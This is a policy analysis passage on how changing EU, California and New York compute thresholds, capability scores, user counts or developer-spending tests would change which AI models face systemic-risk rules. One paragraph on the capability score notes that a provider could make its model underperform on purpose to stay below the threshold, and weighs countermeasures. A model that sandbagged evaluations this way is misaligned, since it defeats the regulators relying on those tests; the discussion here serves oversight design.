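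## How changing the thresholds would move these models

The European Commission is reviewing the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must advise every year on the state's definitions. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove every known Chinese and European model from the stricter tier. A capability test would instead add Chinese models that may fall below every compute threshold.

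### Raising the EU threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended this increase in their 2025 study. They think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In their view, 10^25 FLOP captures too many, including previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

Of the 25 models with a figure on Epoch AI's list, 23 would drop out. Grok 3 would stay, and Claude Opus 4 might. GPT-4.5 is among the 23, but evidence from its chips suggests it would stay too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably drop out, because Epoch AI infers from Anthropic's comments on the model's cost that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

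Among newer models, Kimi K3, the largest Qwen3.8 and Mistral Large 4 would leave the stricter tier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is 3 per cent short of the current threshold, would no longer be a borderline case. The leading American models of late 2026 would probably stay. As far as public estimates show, the tier would then contain only American models.

Mistral would benefit soonest, because Large 4 probably has systemic-risk duties already. Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B would never have those duties if the change took effect before August 2027. All these models would keep the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. V4-Pro could use the open-source exemption if its release meets the conditions, but the licences of K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 probably rule it out.

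The EU rule would still differ from California's. A start-up with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and no revenue would have the full systemic-risk duties in the EU but only the lighter duties in California.

Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. If that run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

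| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | 10^25 (current) | 5 × 10^25 (a tenth of Grok 4) | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 7.0 × 10^26 | Above | Probably above | Probably above |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Almost certainly above | Probably above | Not settled |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Probably below | Below |
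| Kimi K3 | 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^25 | Almost certainly above | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.3 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Probably above | Probably below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 10^25 | Probably above | Below | Below |

Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since its release in July 2025, the largest run is now around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be just high enough to exclude Grok 3. A moving threshold also makes planning harder, because a rival's larger run could change a model's status while its developer is still training it.

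### Where the Commission's review stands

The Commission had not changed the threshold by early December 2026. It can change the threshold and add capability benchmarks through a delegated act, without amending the Act itself. The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, so a change adopted that December would be unlikely to take effect before March 2027.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

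The Commission made the review a priority for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note seen by MLex and cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission could therefore raise the compute threshold well before it has a capability test to cover the models that fall below the new threshold.

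In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, met on 18 November. Uuk's summary of the Commission's account of the meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold.

### Forecasts for an unchanged threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how much training compute future models will use, then counted the models above each threshold. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If the threshold were instead set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models above it each year.

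Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010.

| Start of year | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
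|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario requires a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only one or two developers keep up. Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast for 2027 yet. Public estimates put only four models (Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4) above 10^26 FLOP, with varying confidence, and there are no public figures for the leading models of 2026.

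If the median is right, about as many models will be above 10^26 at the start of 2027 as Epoch AI found above 10^25 in mid-2025. Raising the threshold tenfold would then delay reaching that number of models by only about a year and a half.

The number of covered models matters because the regulator is small. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one person for each model on Epoch AI's list. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, the same staff would have three to eight models each by the end of 2028, though many of those models will be old and need little attention.

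### Adding a capability score

In *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren design a capability test that combines four benchmarks into one score. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

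Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. The report uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results on which models differ most. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the score is

S = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

As an illustration, the authors set the threshold at GPT-4o's score of 0.99. They tested 33 models, including these:

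| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024 version) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.49 | No |

Using this test alongside the compute threshold would have extended coverage to DeepSeek-V3 and probably to o3-mini and Qwen-2.5 72B. Replacing the threshold with the test would have added the same models but removed Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3 Opus and, narrowly, Mistral Large 2 from coverage.

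Capability scores can be as disputable as compute figures. Llama's GPQA result was 35.9 per cent in this report, but 51.1 per cent in the tests DeepSeek published with V3. Using DeepSeek's figure would raise Llama's score to 1.02, just above the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, below even the small Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The report presents its table as a proof of concept and says that a real test would have to be much more rigorous.

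A provider could also make its model underperform on purpose. The report proposes banning training on the test questions and using the regulator's result instead of the provider's if the regulator's is substantially better with the same method. It also argues that low scores would put off customers. That deterrent is weaker for a model just above the threshold, since losing a point or two would hardly affect sales.

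The test would now cover almost every serious model if GPT-4o were the reference model. A model passes by scoring about 61 per cent on each benchmark, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro, V4-Flash and Kimi K3, all much stronger than V3, would pass easily. The report therefore recommends updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

The choice of reference model would decide the close cases. By DeepSeek's own results on reasoning tests, V4-Pro would meet a threshold set at GPT-5.2's level but not one set at GPT-5.4's. On the Artificial Analysis index for August 2026, a threshold at Claude Opus 4.8's score of 57 would include K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Of these, probably only GLM-5.3 would be newly covered, because the other two are almost certainly above the EU compute threshold already. Lowering the threshold by five points would add Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single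 server.

The choice of benchmark matters just as much. In the scores Mistral reported in October, a threshold of 50 per cent on the firm's cybersecurity index would add DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (57 per cent) but leave out K3 (41 per cent). A general index better fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, while a cybersecurity index is more closely related to one of the dangers the Act is meant to address.

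### Counting users

Annex XIII already lets the Commission consider a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a second report in the same collection, covers this criterion. If having 10,000 registered business users in the EU were enough on its own, the stricter tier, which already includes the large models that American companies sell through their APIs, would probably gain many of their small, cheap ones, such as o4-mini.

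A test based on user numbers would not count Doubao's users in China or companies that download Chinese open weights. It would therefore mostly add models from companies that the AI Office already supervises, and it would cover GLM-5.3 only if enough European businesses bought access directly from Z.ai.

### Testing the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating by company instead of by model in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Coverage would depend on features such as a company's spending on AI research and development, and they suggest $1 billion a year as a possible threshold. They argue that many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its weights and uses unreleased models, and that rules tied to single models miss these risks.

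OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all be covered. Alibaba and ByteDance, which no state law covers today, would almost certainly be covered too. If the duties applied to everything a covered company develops, they would also extend to gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B. In that case, it would no longer matter whether GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. Safe Superintelligence would be covered once it spent enough, even if it had no revenue.

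A threshold based on research and development spending could miss efficient smaller developers. Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan, or $300 million, on research and development in 2024, according to its share prospectus. Its spending has grown since, but a company of roughly that size produced GLM-5.3. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish comparable accounts, and Mistral could fall above or below the threshold. The rule would also need to define carefully which spending counts, because a company like Alibaba could book AI research under its cloud or retail business.

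The revenue rule in California and New York is already half of this test. If the two states dropped the compute condition and kept the $500 million revenue threshold, their laws would immediately cover Alibaba, ByteDance and Nvidia, and probably Mistral in January 2027. But they would also cover any large company that trains a small language model, unless the states added another condition.

### Restoring New York's distillation clause

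The clause that New York deleted in March 2026 would have added few models under its original terms. It would add more if legislators restored it to the amended Act, which no longer requires a developer to have spent $100 million on frontier models. If they also changed the definition of a frontier developer to match, a developer would need only one distilled model costing more than $5 million to be covered.

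At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, pre-training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost about $6 million and Kimi K3 about $25 million to $39 million. Both would meet the cost test, so DeepSeek and Moonshot could become frontier developers in New York if their models were distilled from a version of Claude trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the same were true of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, Alibaba would be a large frontier developer because of its revenue.

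But New York would have to prove the distillation, and Anthropic's records don't show which model a company trained on Claude's outputs. GLM-5.3 might fall outside the rule anyway, because the old clause probably did not cover using a model to grade answers and clean data, which is how Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude.

The clause would be easiest to apply to American companies that distil their own models, because they hold the records for both the teacher and student models. The main effect would be that these companies have to publish new transparency reports on small models.

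### Should the laws keep using compute?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argue that compute is known in advance, that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design, and that it rises with cost, so a threshold spares small companies. They recommend thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. Heim and three co-authors also advised raising the EU threshold.

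Sara Hooker argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that small models increasingly beat much larger ones, and that better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when answering all improve a model without much training compute. A fixed threshold would therefore become outdated. Hooker preferred thresholds that change over time, combined with an index of several risk measures. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that a compute threshold could lock in particular technologies and business models.

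Later models supported much of Hooker's case. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B with less compute, GPT-5 probably did the same to GPT-4.5, and extra reasoning when answering has become standard.

No model known to be below 10^25 FLOP has led the field since the Act took effect. The first models to reach a new level of ability came from companies with very large training budgets, and efficient models followed some months later. Compute is therefore still a reasonable guide to which companies will reach a new level first, but a poor guide to which will have the same ability half a year later, as GLM-5.3's skill at cyberattacks showed.

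Erben and colleagues ask what the EU wants the threshold to identify. If regulators mainly want early warning of new dangers, they can use a high threshold that moves with the frontier, and it matters little that K3 or Mistral Large 4 would no longer be covered. If they want safeguards on every model that could, for example, help a criminal break into a hospital's network, the threshold would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. It would soon cover far more models than 36 people can examine.

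Combining a compute threshold with a check on performance is more practical. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They mean this to catch false declarations, but it would also find honest developers with efficient methods. DeepSeek-V3 would have stood out in 2024, and V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 would stand out now. The Commission could then designate the few that matter. This check would make the case for raising the threshold to 10^26 much stronger.

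### California's annual review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether the legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can't change them itself. Governor Newsom's November proposals would add duties for covered developers but wouldn't move any model across the threshold.

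The statute requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it. The department should also consider how simple a test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all of these criteria. A capability score does badly at telling developers in advance whether they will be covered, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Research spending is hard for outsiders to verify.

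The department could also consider the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. If California adopted it and kept its revenue test, Alibaba would become a large frontier developer because of Qwen3.8, and Nvidia because of Nemotron-4 340B. Moonshot would be a frontier developer because of Kimi K3, and its duties would depend on its revenue. Mistral would have the lighter duties at first and probably the full set in 2027, when its 2026 revenue would count. DeepSeek's coverage would again depend on the last 3 per cent of V4-Pro's compute, but this time it could not argue that the model is too weak to matter, because California's law allows no rebuttal.
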